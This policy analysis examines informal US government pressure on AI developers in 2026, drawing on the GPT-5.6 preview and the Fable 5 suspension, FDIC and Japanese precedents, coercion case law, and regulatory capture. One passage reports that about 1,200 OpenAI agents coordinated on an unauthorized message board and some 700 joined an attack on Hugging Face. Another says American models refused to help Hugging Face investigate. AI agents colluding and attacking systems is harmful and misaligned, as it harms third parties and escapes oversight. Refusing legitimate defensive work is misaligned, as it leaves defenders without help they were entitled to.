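Officials don't publish their requests. The public learned about the limits on GPT-5.6 because OpenAI chose to disclose them. The Center for American Progress quotes a post in which Altman called the limited preview "bad news" and said the company had been planning an open launch. Another company could have presented the same preview as its own idea. The senators asked how the administration records the model changes it stipulates, including informal ones made under the prospect of export controls.

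There is no public standard either. The June order left the threshold for a covered model to a classified process, and the Cato Institute (2026) noted that the criteria for evaluating models would also stay unpublished. The senators wanted to know how officials distinguish between an isolated jailbreak, a fixable vulnerability, and a capability that creates unacceptable risk, which was the central question in the dispute over Fable 5.

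Without a standard, officials can also avoid giving reasons. Arthur Rothrock runs Legion, a small company that makes AI software for lawyers and was building products with Fable 5. In a sworn statement for Protect Democracy's lawsuit, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026), he complains that the government never disclosed its criteria for suspending Anthropic's models or for restoring them.

It is also unclear who decides. In their letter, the senators name seven federal bodies that might have a role and ask which officials are responsible. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies setting up the classified tests, has lost a third of its staff. If a dangerous model gets through, each agency can plausibly say that the decision belonged to another. The more formal case at least had a named official,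 since Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic.

People who depend on a model get no notice. Rothrock learned of the June directive when Fable 5 stopped working in the middle of a project. Two Legion engineers were using the model at the time. The directive gave customers no way to request that their access be restored. Legion sued on June 23, but the government withdrew the directive a week later, and Legion dropped the case before any court ruled.

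Outsiders also can't check whether officials treat similar cases alike. Rothrock says the capability that prompted the directive remained available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the government did not act against. During the suspension, officials let selected organizations use Mythos 5 again, but Legion wasn't among them and never found out why. Officials may have had good reasons for both decisions. For example, Amazon's report concerned Fable 5, and they may have had no similar report about GPT-5.5.

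The last gap matters most for safety, because nobody has published evidence on whether the interventions reduced any risk. The government could say, for example, how many serious flaws the early users of GPT-5.6 fixed during the 13-day preview. Companies and private evaluators have published more about the companies' own incidents. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) cites the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. The two groups found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that some 700 took part in the attack. No comparable account exists of what the government learned from reviewing GPT-5.6 or from withdrawing Fable 5.

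### Why Congress knows little more

The senators argued that the Commerce Department must keep Congress fully informed when it uses export controls, because Congress delegated that power to it. A private request uses no delegated power, so this argument does not apply, and Congress has a weaker claim to be told about it.

The senators who wrote in August belonged to the minority party, which can't issue subpoenas on its own. *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators wrote again in October to ask about industry's influence on the framework. Democrats will control the House from January 2027, and its committees can then demand the documents, although administrations often resist such demands for months.

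Congress has also had to consider legislation without seeing the program that the legislation supports. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies and agencies share information about software flaws. It relies on a law, due to expire on September 30, that protects companies from liability when they share such information. According to Protect Democracy, a senior official acknowledged that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without a renewal. But the government had not published the terms on which companies take part, and the records it listed in October don't appear to include them.

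Records requests are too slow to make up for this lack of information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the federal backlog reached a record high in the 2025 fiscal year. Rothrock filed several requests about the export restrictions in mid-June. The first agency to respond took 58 days to refuse to expedite his request, and by then Fable 5 had been back for over a month.

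The companies that know what officials want have little reason to complain. Industry representatives were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it imposed export controls on them, according to a Politico report cited by PYMNTS. So their silence is poor evidence that the process works well.

### Who bears the cost without a voice

A frontier developer can at least argue with officials before it agrees to a request. Other people bear part of the burden but usually take no part in these discussions.

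Foreign users are the clearest case. The June directive did not distinguish between allies and adversaries. All of Legion's developers except Rothrock work in Canada, and he says he now makes hiring decisions without knowing whether a future restriction will depend on nationality. Foreign governments can complain through diplomatic channels, but a hospital or software firm abroad mostly has to wait.

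Small companies find it harder to protect themselves against sudden suspensions. Legion could add backup models from other suppliers or run its own, but this would take engineers away from its product. Whether that is prudent depends on how likely another suspension is, which Rothrock has no way to estimate. He had sued the government before giving this account, and Legion lost access for only 18 days, before any product built on Fable 5 had launched. But his basic point, that a company can plan around a strict rule if it can read it, doesn't depend on how much Legion lost.

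Security defenders outside the preview lose time. If a model's early users are mostly large companies, the maintainers of widely used free software may get it later, even though many large companies run their code. Protect Democracy says independent developers seemingly have no way to become trusted partners. The senators give the related example of Hugging Face, which had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack on it because American models refused to help. This shows that overly restricted models can hurt defenders, but the senators don't show that government pressure caused the refusals.

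A company that doesn't know the criteria for early access can't tell whether a rival got it on merit, and it can't apply for access itself. Officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the August briefings, according to The Next Web. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework.

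The Center for American Progress also worries about political favoritism. It gives two hypothetical examples. In one, officials secretly let the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which his family has invested. The center doesn't claim that either has happened. According to the government's description of the emails, officials chose the trusted partners from customer lists that the companies had submitted. That offers some reassurance, because a favored organization would probably need to be on a developer's list first. But developers also have reason to list organizations that officials like, and outsiders can't check for favoritism without the names or the selection criteria.

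### The case for confidentiality

Some of this secrecy protects people. If, on June 12, officials had published how to get around Fable 5's safeguards, anyone could have tried the method on similar models that were still available. Foreign spies could use a published list of trusted partners to choose which companies to hack for early access to a powerful model. Publishing the exact tests would help a developer train its model to pass them without making it safer.

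Speed is another reason to use informal pressure. A formal federal rule commonly takes a year or more from proposal to final text, while leading developers release new models every few weeks or months. A rule written for June's models might well have missed the risks of Astra in September. Officials who work privately can also correct a mistake quickly. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 in less than three weeks and did not have to defend its original decision in public.

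Companies also tell officials more in confidence. A developer is more likely to admit that its safeguards are weak, or to share an unfinished model, if competitors and plaintiffs' lawyers won't find out. Bank supervisors have long kept their examinations secret for similar reasons, since news of a problem at a bank can start a run on it. If disclosure led developers to share less, the government would know less about the risks, even though the public could see more documents.

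These are good reasons to withhold technical findings, customer lists and test questions, but much weaker reasons to withhold the procedure. Knowing which official will sign the decision or how long a review may last doesn't help a developer cheat on a test. Protect Democracy accepts this distinction and says it doesn't want the classified benchmarks.

The government also claims that the seven-page framework itself is exempt from disclosure, partly on national security grounds. The national security exemption applies only to classified information, and Protect Democracy says the administration acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. At the time, an unnamed official said this didn't oblige the White House to "broadcast" it. The text may contain a few classified passages, or officials may have classified it later. In either case, a court could review the document privately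 and order the release of any harmless parts, but the government says no part can be separated out.

### The FDIC's pause letters

Some secret requests from an American bank regulator recently became public. From March 2022, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, sent letters to about two dozen banks that were planning or offering cryptocurrency services. The FDIC asked them to pause those services, or not to expand them, while it studied the risks.

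The letters were polite, and one "respectfully" asked a bank to pause all its crypto activity. But few banks would have felt free to refuse their own supervisor. The FDIC told some of them that it hadn't yet decided what paperwork the activity would require and would let them know later, so they had to wait.

The public learned about the letters in stages. In October 2023 the FDIC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, reported that the letters existed and criticized the agency for giving banks no clear timetable or end point. The crypto exchange Coinbase then sought copies through a research firm, which sued in June 2024 after the FDIC refused. The FDIC released heavily redacted letters that December. The judge doubted that the agency had made a good-faith effort to redact carefully and ordered it to try again. It released less redacted versions in January 2025. A month later, under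 new leadership, it released 175 more documents on its own initiative.

Crypto companies took the FDIC's letters to banks as proof that regulators had tried to cut their industry off from banking. However, the letters mostly concerned services that banks themselves offered, such as letting customers buy bitcoin, and dealt much less with whether a crypto company could open an account. The supervisors also had reason for concern, because the large crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The release of the letters allowed people to debate whether the FDIC's requests were justified, when before they could only argue about what it had requested.

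Disclosure came almost three years after the first letter, too late to help a bank that had already abandoned its plans. It also depended on an inspector general who mentioned the letters and on a company rich enough to sue. But the FDIC could release the letters with the banks' names removed, which suggests that an agency can disclose what it asked of a company without naming the company.

### Japan's rules on administrative guidance

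Japan regulates informal requests by law. Its officials call them administrative guidance, and for decades ministries used them to steer whole industries. In 1965 the trade ministry asked steelmakers to cut production, and Sumitomo Metal refused. The ministry then threatened to limit the company's imports of coking coal, which it needed to make steel, and Sumitomo gave in.

The Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 1994, lets officials keep making requests but tries to remove threats of this kind.

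- Officials must stay within their agency's responsibilities and treat compliance as voluntary.
- They may not penalize anyone for declining.
- They must make clear what they want, why they want it and which official is responsible.
- If they ask orally, the recipient can request a written version, which they must provide unless this would cause special administrative difficulty.
- If they make the same request of several companies, they must set guidelines in advance and normally publish them.

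Amendments that took effect in 2015 address the background threat more directly. An official who mentions a power over permits or licenses while making a request must cite the law and explain why its conditions are met. A company that receives guidance to correct a legal violation can also ask the agency to stop if it thinks the legal conditions for the guidance have not been met.

In June 2023 Japan's privacy regulator issued guidance telling OpenAI not to collect sensitive personal data for training without consent, and to explain in Japanese how it used people's data. The regulator published a summary almost immediately and said it might take further steps. Anyone could see what it had asked for, but checking whether OpenAI complied was harder.

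A 2024 case better tests whether a company can decline. After a data leak at LY Corporation, which runs the messaging app LINE, Japan's communications ministry asked the company to review its relationship with Naver, a South Korean company that partly owned it, including Naver's stake. Because the request was public, South Koreans could object, and many did. In July LY reported that changing its ownership would be difficult in the short term. The ministry welcomed LY's security improvements, and no penalty for leaving the ownership unchanged became public.

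The rules work less well when a company wants to stay on good terms with its regulator. The company has to ask for a written copy, and asking can look like preparing for a dispute. Foreign trade negotiators complained for years after 1994 that ministries still gave guidance orally and that companies hesitated to request it in writing. The act also sets no fine for officials who ignore it, and its chapter on guidance exempts local governments, though many have similar rules of their own. Above all, the written copy goes to the company, so the act protects companies much better than it informs anyone else.

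If such a law had been in force in June 2026, OpenAI could have asked for the terms of its preview in writing and learned which official was responsible. Anyone who hinted at export controls would have had to explain why those controls applied to GPT-5.6. But Legion and Congress would still have known nothing unless OpenAI chose to tell them.

### What a disclosure rule for AI could contain

A rule for AI could combine Japan's protections with a public log. Congress could require officials to record in the log any request that a developer delay, limit, change or withdraw a model. The duty would have to cover phone calls and meetings, or officials would stop making these requests by email. The log could leave out ordinary technical questions so that testers and engineers can still talk freely.

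Most entries could become public after 90 days. Computer security researchers already follow a similar practice. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Officials who needed longer could extend the delay by giving written reasons to a congressional committee with security clearance.

The table below applies this to GPT-5.6. The timings are only suggestions.

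| Log entry | What the public knows about GPT-5.6 | When officials could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the request | Two White House offices, but no responsible official | After 90 days |
| What they asked for | A preview limited to approved customers | After 90 days |
| The standard | Nothing official | Before any request |
| The reason | An unnamed source's comparison with Mythos | After 90 days |
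| Any legal power they mentioned | Reports of a warning, but no power cited | After 90 days |
| Who got early access | About 20 companies, unnamed | Criteria in advance, names after general release |
| What the company changed | "Many changes" | After 90 days, without technical details |
| Whether the risk fell | Nothing | After a year |

OpenAI or unnamed sources supplied nearly everything in the middle column. A log would make the public less dependent on these sources, and companies could check it against their own records. Developers could publish their own accounts without waiting for Congress, for example by stating with each new model whether any government had asked them to delay or change it. Telephone and internet companies already report how many secret national security demands they receive, in broad ranges that the law permits.

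Bills in Congress so far concentrate on developers. The Frontier Act, summarized by the Office of Representative Trahan (2026), would require them to report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The largest developers would also have to hire independent verifiers. The Center for American Progress wants any restriction on a model to come with mandatory disclosure, whatever legal authority the government uses. A disclosure rule for informal pressure would also need to cover requests for which officials claim no legal authority.

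Officials could still leave an awkward request out of the log. An inspector general with access to agencies' emails and calendars could look for missing entries each year and report the number to Congress. The White House offices that approached OpenAI have no inspector general, so Congress would have to give the job to someone else, such as its audit office, the GAO.

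## When a request becomes unlawful coercion

Even a complete public log of officials' requests would not settle whether the officials were entitled to make them. American courts have addressed this mainly in free speech cases. Under the First Amendment, officials may criticize what people publish and try to persuade a company to stop distributing it, but they may not use threats to make it stop. Otherwise, they could use private businesses to censor speech that the government cannot censor directly.

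### Three Supreme Court cases

The rule goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island state commission on youth morality sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18. The commission had no power to ban a book or fine anyone. In its notices, it thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation but also mentioned its duty to recommend prosecutions, and a police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the distributor had done. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 notices, stopped supplying the listed books and sent unsold copies back.

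Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 8–1. It reasoned that the wholesaler had not complied voluntarily, because people do not lightly ignore "thinly veiled threats" of prosecution. The scheme suppressed books that no judge had found obscene, and it gave the publishers no hearing. But the Court left officials free to advise a distributor privately on how to obey a valid law.

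*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned pressure on insurers. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator when a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018. Her department was already investigating insurance policies endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, and some of those policies broke state law. According to the NRA, Vullo told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. She also sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms later paid millions of dollars in settlements and gave up NRA-endorsed policies.

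The Court held unanimously that, if these allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. She could enforce insurance law and condemn the NRA, but she could not use her enforcement power to punish its advocacy. In 2025, however, an appeals court dismissed the NRA's claim for damages against Vullo because earlier cases had not clearly established that her conduct was unlawful.

*Murthy v. Missouri*, decided four weeks after *Vullo*, shows how difficult such a case is to bring. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials who had pressed platforms to remove posts about Covid-19 and elections. The Court rejected the suit six to three without deciding whether the officials had coerced anyone. To get an order against future pressure, each plaintiff had to show that a particular official was likely to cause a platform to restrict that plaintiff's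 posts. The majority found that none had shown this, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate content and had restricted some of these users before the officials got involved. The three dissenting justices thought one user had shown enough.

In *Vullo* the Court discussed four factors that lower courts use to tell coercion from persuasion:

- Tone covers the official's choice of words and manner, such as whether the official kept asking after a refusal.
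- Authority matters because a company is less likely to ignore someone with direct power over it. It isn't essential, since the Rhode Island commission had no power to punish anyone.
- Perceived threat concerns how the company understood the message, which judges often infer from what it did next.
- Mention of consequences is strong evidence of coercion if the official named a penalty, but a hint can be enough.

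Judges consider the whole exchange in context, without treating any single factor as decisive, and ask whether the company could reasonably have understood it as a threat of official punishment.

### The factors applied to GPT-5.6

OpenAI never sued over the limits on GPT-5.6, so no judge has applied these factors to them. The public evidence would support arguments on both sides.

| Factor | Evidence of coercion | Evidence of persuasion |
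|---|---|---|
| Tone | Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without approval | OpenAI called it a request and described the talks as collaborative |
| Authority | The Commerce Department controls exports | The White House offices that made the request don't regulate developers |
| Perceived threat | OpenAI accepted terms it disliked and submitted customers' names | OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary and criticized the process openly |
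| Consequences | Officials had forced a rival's models offline two weeks earlier | No public account has an official naming a penalty |

OpenAI's lawyers would rely on the timing. Lutnick's department had just issued the directive against Anthropic, so he hardly needed to mention that power when he called. The same words from a science adviser would have carried less weight.

The government's lawyers would point out that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary and as the quickest way to a wider release, as Roytburg and Nolan reported. The company also complained in public. A frightened company might have kept quiet, although one that wanted to limit future demands might have complained despite its fear.

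A judge might well let such a case past its first stage, when courts assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, as the Supreme Court did in *Vullo*. OpenAI would find it harder to win at trial without a message or witness connecting the request to a penalty. It would have strong evidence of coercion if Lutnick had told Altman that GPT-5.6 would get the same treatment as Fable 5, but almost none if only CAISI's testers had spoken to the company and had suggested two more weeks of work.

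### Is releasing a model speech?

Coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment. As Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote in a separate opinion in *Vullo*, a court must also find that the coercion interfered with protected speech. A carmaker that delayed a new engine under the same pressure would need a different legal argument. OpenAI would therefore have to show that releasing a model is speech, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

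The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and officials told him he needed an export license. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then loosened its rules, so the opinion is not binding. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

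But computer code also performs tasks. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking the copy protection on DVDs was speech. It still upheld an order against posting the program, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because nobody can read billions of numbers as an explanation. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted to do with his program. Export rules already generally exempt published software that anyone can freely obtain.

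OpenAI sells access to GPT-5.6 but did not publish its weights, so its First Amendment claim would have to rest on the text the model produces or the choices made in training it. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts as expression, but Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that this would hold if the platform left the decisions to an AI system. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Users may have a better argument than developers, because the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information.

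If a court did treat the release as speech, the government could reply that its concern was the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, not any opinion the model might express. Under *Corley*, that would probably justify a short, narrow delay. The approval of individual customers would be more vulnerable, because the officials who approved GPT-5.6's early users had no published standard. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let a mayor grant or refuse permits for newspaper racks without a fixed standard, because officials with that much discretion can quietly favor speakers they like.

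The First Amendment protects a developer's own statements more clearly than it protects its models. Whether or not a court would treat GPT-5.6 as protected speech, OpenAI's written objection to the government's access process is clearly protected, and officials could not lawfully punish the company for it. If they did, OpenAI could claim retaliation, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon.

### Challenging a request without a speech claim

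A developer could also argue that officials exceeded their legal powers. The usual route is the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law that lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. Courts normally review only "final agency action", which means officials must have reached a definite decision that has legal consequences.

Most requests fail this test. In *Reliable Automatic Sprinkler v. CPSC* (2003), staff at the Consumer Product Safety Commission told a company that they intended to find its sprinklers hazardous and asked it to take corrective action voluntarily. The federal appeals court in Washington would not hear the company's challenge, because the commission had not yet ordered anything.

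An informal statement can count as final if it leaves people no choice. On February 27, 2026, Hegseth wrote on social media that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, effective immediately. The government later argued that he could not have meant this literally, since he had no authority to order it. Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She reasoned that if a lack of authority made an order unreviewable, courts could never strike down the orders that most clearly exceed an official's powers.

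Lin ruled against nine departments and agencies that had ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products. But she ruled for five others, including the Commerce Department, because their records showed steps towards complying with Trump's ban but no completed decision. An agency that only makes phone calls and takes preliminary steps is therefore harder to sue than one that issues a written order.

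For GPT-5.6, the approval or rejection of a particular customer is most likely to count as a final decision. OpenAI would still have to identify a legal consequence, and the White House said that no permission was "required or granted". The source of the request is also a problem, because the president is not an agency under the 1946 law and courts generally treat White House staff who only advise the president the same way.

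The directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was plainly a decision with legal consequences, but Anthropic would have faced a different obstacle in court, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the part on judicial review. Anthropic could still have claimed that the directive violated the Constitution or fell entirely outside the export law. Courts seldom accept the second kind of claim, which the Supreme Court compared to a "Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025).

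A developer therefore faces a request that is too informal for a court to review, backed by the threat of an order that is largely exempt from review. This strengthens the threat, because a company that refuses can't count on a court to undo the punishment quickly.

### Why developers seldom sue

Courts are slow compared with product launches. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on March 9 and obtained a temporary order from Judge Lin on March 26. Those 17 days were very quick for a court, but the limited preview of GPT-5.6 lasted only 13 days. The appeals court in Washington took 200 days to decide Anthropic's other case.

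A developer also has to keep dealing with the officials it sues. ABC News reported that on the night of the Fable directive, Anthropic called the matter a "misunderstanding" and said it hoped to restore access quickly. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, yet it negotiated with the Commerce Department and had both models back within three weeks. A lawsuit might have taken longer and would have required Anthropic to argue in public about a flaw in its safeguards.

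Suing becomes more attractive once officials have carried out their threat, because the company then has less to lose. Anthropic's lawsuit did not end its relations with the government. By August, according to Lin, officials were discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos in several sensitive areas. Other developers may therefore overestimate how much a lawsuit would harm them, though few companies could risk testing this as Anthropic did.

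### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

This dispute included explicit threats, unlike the GPT-5.6 talks. When Hegseth gave Anthropic its three-day deadline in February, he said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk if it refused. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to force the company to supply Claude without its restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since Claude would be a danger to national security under the first and indispensable under the second.

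Anthropic went to two courts because Hegseth had based the designation on two laws. Challenges under the 2018 procurement law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, according to the law firm Jones Walker. Anthropic challenged the designation made under an older, narrower defense law before Lin in San Francisco, where it also challenged Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The lawsuits attracted unusual allies, including the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the libertarian Cato Institute, which both joined the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

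To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same anyway. Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, and her evidence on motive came largely from the officials themselves:

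- Hegseth's announcement accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and it came the day after Amodei publicly explained the refusal.
- The four-page memo justifying the designation complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
- The day after the designation became final, the memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.
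- The Pentagon had lived with the same restrictions on Claude for about two years, and had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance during that time.

Lin also found that the narrower law covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement over contract terms. Under her ruling, the Pentagon doesn't have to buy from Anthropic, but it can't punish the company for speaking.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion on September 25. The 2018 law covers a broader range of risks, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. The test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as Bot Mutiny quotes it. The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that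 any replacement supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

*Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (Calvert, 2026), written before either ruling, described Anthropic's claim as one of punishment for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its position. The two courts in effect disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for expressing its position or for sticking to it. They differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing a ban on all federal use of Claude and a boycott by contractors, which went far beyond what a dissatisfied customer needs. The D.C. Circuit considered only whether the Pentagon could remove Claude from its own supply chain.

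The officials' own words support Lin's view of the motive. But Hegseth threatened the designation over the contract term two days before Amodei publicly refused, which supports the D.C. Circuit's view. He may well have wanted to punish both the refusal and the publicity. If so, the outcome depends on how much proof a court requires that he would have acted on the refusal alone.

Neither ruling is likely to be final. In its petition for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse predicts that the full court will step in, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings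 for the executive branch. In the other case, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit's distinction could matter well beyond military contracts. A developer that turns down a safety request is also refusing to do something, whatever reasons it gives. If courts treat the refusal as conduct, officials can use any applicable formal power and say they are responding to the refusal. The argument would be weaker outside procurement, because the government would not be choosing what to buy.

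### How far a ruling could reach

If OpenAI had sued over GPT-5.6 and won on free speech grounds, the court would probably have ordered officials not to threaten the company. The officials could still have asked for a limited preview, and OpenAI could have agreed. They would also have faced little risk of paying damages themselves. The NRA sued Vullo under a law that allows damages claims against state officials, but no equivalent law covers federal officials. In *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to allow damages claims against federal officers for First Amendment retaliation.

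A ruling might also push officials towards formal orders, which would make their decisions easier to see. But if they chose export controls, a developer could have fewer grounds for a challenge.

Courts can do even less when the company doesn't complain. In *Bantam Books* and *Vullo*, officials pressured businesses that had little reason to fight, and those whose speech was at stake sued instead. The Court noted in *Bantam Books* that a distributor who loses a few titles is unlikely to sue, while a publisher has much more at stake. OpenAI was both publisher and distributor of GPT-5.6, so once it agreed to the request, no one outside the deal had a comparable stake.

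The customers who had to wait could sue instead, but *Murthy* would make it hard for them to establish standing. They would have to show that OpenAI would have given them access without the request, and OpenAI has said it had its own reasons for a phased release. They would also need to show that officials were likely to keep them from getting a future model. Foreign customers abroad could not make the free speech argument, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreigners outside the United States have no First Amendment rights. An American company that OpenAI left off the list would first have to find out whether officials had rejected its name or had never seen it.

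## How private talks can serve companies or officials instead of the public

Courts can sometimes help a company that objects to what officials ask of it, but they can do little about a private deal that benefits both sides and harms the public. If the deal shifts regulation towards the company's interests, this is usually called regulatory capture. Officials can also use the talks for their own ends, such as rewarding a friendly company or punishing a critical one.

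### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler gave the theory of regulatory capture its best-known form in 1971. He argued that industries try to use the government's power to forbid, compel, tax and subsidize, and that regulation is as a rule "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit. A few companies may each gain a lot from a favorable rule, such as a limit on new competitors, while each customer loses only a little and has less reason to fight it. Readers now identify Stigler's article with the idea, although, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, it never used the phrase "regulatory capture".

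Stigler's claim is too sweeping. An essay in ProMarket, published fifty years after his article, puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. The economist Sam Peltzman takes a more moderate view, according to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He accepts that a rule can improve safety and still favor large companies. For instance, drug makers must prove that new medicines are safe, and established firms can afford this far more easily than small ones.

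Under Carpenter and Moss's (2013) stricter definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured only if it shifts "consistently or repeatedly" from the public interest towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". A company can therefore benefit from a decision without having captured the regulator. An accuser has to say what the public interest was, then show that policy moved away from it and that the industry intended and helped cause the shift.

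The public interest is the hardest part to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for it in statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This works badly for informal pressure on AI developers, because no statute says what the review of frontier models is for. The nearest substitute is the June 2026 executive order, which the White House revised after hearing from the industry.

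Accusations of regulatory capture are much more common than proof. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call weak evidence an open secret of the field and quote a 1974 complaint that research on capture had not been systematic.

### How private talks invite it

Officials often depend on a company for the facts they need to judge it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, companies know more than regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those companies for it. In a private meeting, no independent expert is present to challenge a misleading answer.

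Government testers reduce officials' reliance on companies but don't end it. The Commerce Department's June directive against Fable 5 followed a report from Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic and also sells its own models. Amazon's finding may have been sound, but officials were relying on a company with a financial stake in the matter.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed people who work on AI policy, because most information about this kind of influence isn't public. One former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating strategy with the military, which knows its own statistics far better than its critics do.

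Companies can also gain influence through staff who move between government and industry. An interviewee recalled that a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first forum on AI. An official who hopes for such a job may treat a company leniently even if no one offers a bribe. However, few people understand frontier models without having worked for a developer, so a government that refused to hire from the industry would depend even more on companies for facts.

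Large companies also get more meetings. Wei and colleagues cite a count showing that 77% of the registered meetings senior European Commission members held on AI in 2023 were with the industry. In spring 2026, Axios named only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as companies that White House officials had briefed on early plans for an executive order. Meta and xAI weren't named, but their chief executives could reach the president by phone. Start-ups and hospitals usually have neither kind of access.

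Finally, officials may base a standard on what the leading companies already do. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this because it spares them new costs while their competitors have to catch up. Three leading developers commented on the draft of the August framework, which calls for a high-security environment and detailed access logs. Companies of that size have other reasons to build such systems, but a smaller developer might have to start from nothing.

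Copying the leading companies can be reasonable, since their methods have at least proved workable. Officials can limit the harm to newcomers by stating the result they want, such as protecting model weights from theft, and letting each company choose how to achieve it.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held their 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American experts from government, universities and think tanks. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. In 15 interviews, experts said agenda-setting, where companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss, was an important channel of influence. Experts named direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and companies' control over what information they release in nine.

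Most interviewees didn't think companies had captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about rules that protect large companies from competition, which came up in only three interviews. Their main worry differs from Stigler's emphasis on barriers to new competitors, but it fits Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because an industry can also gain at the public's expense by weakening a rule.

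Some of these views are now out of date. One expert thought AI companies weren't yet trying to use regulation against competitors because their products weren't yet commercially successful. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, according to Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). In early 2024, no interviewee thought companies were trying to shape the institutions that would oversee them. Two years later, Axios reported that the White House was considering a working group of technology executives and officials to design the oversight of new models.

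In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) defined 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to exaggerated claims about technology, and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. These included ten prominent cases of people moving between government and industry. In four of the ten, an official kept a stake in a company while in office.

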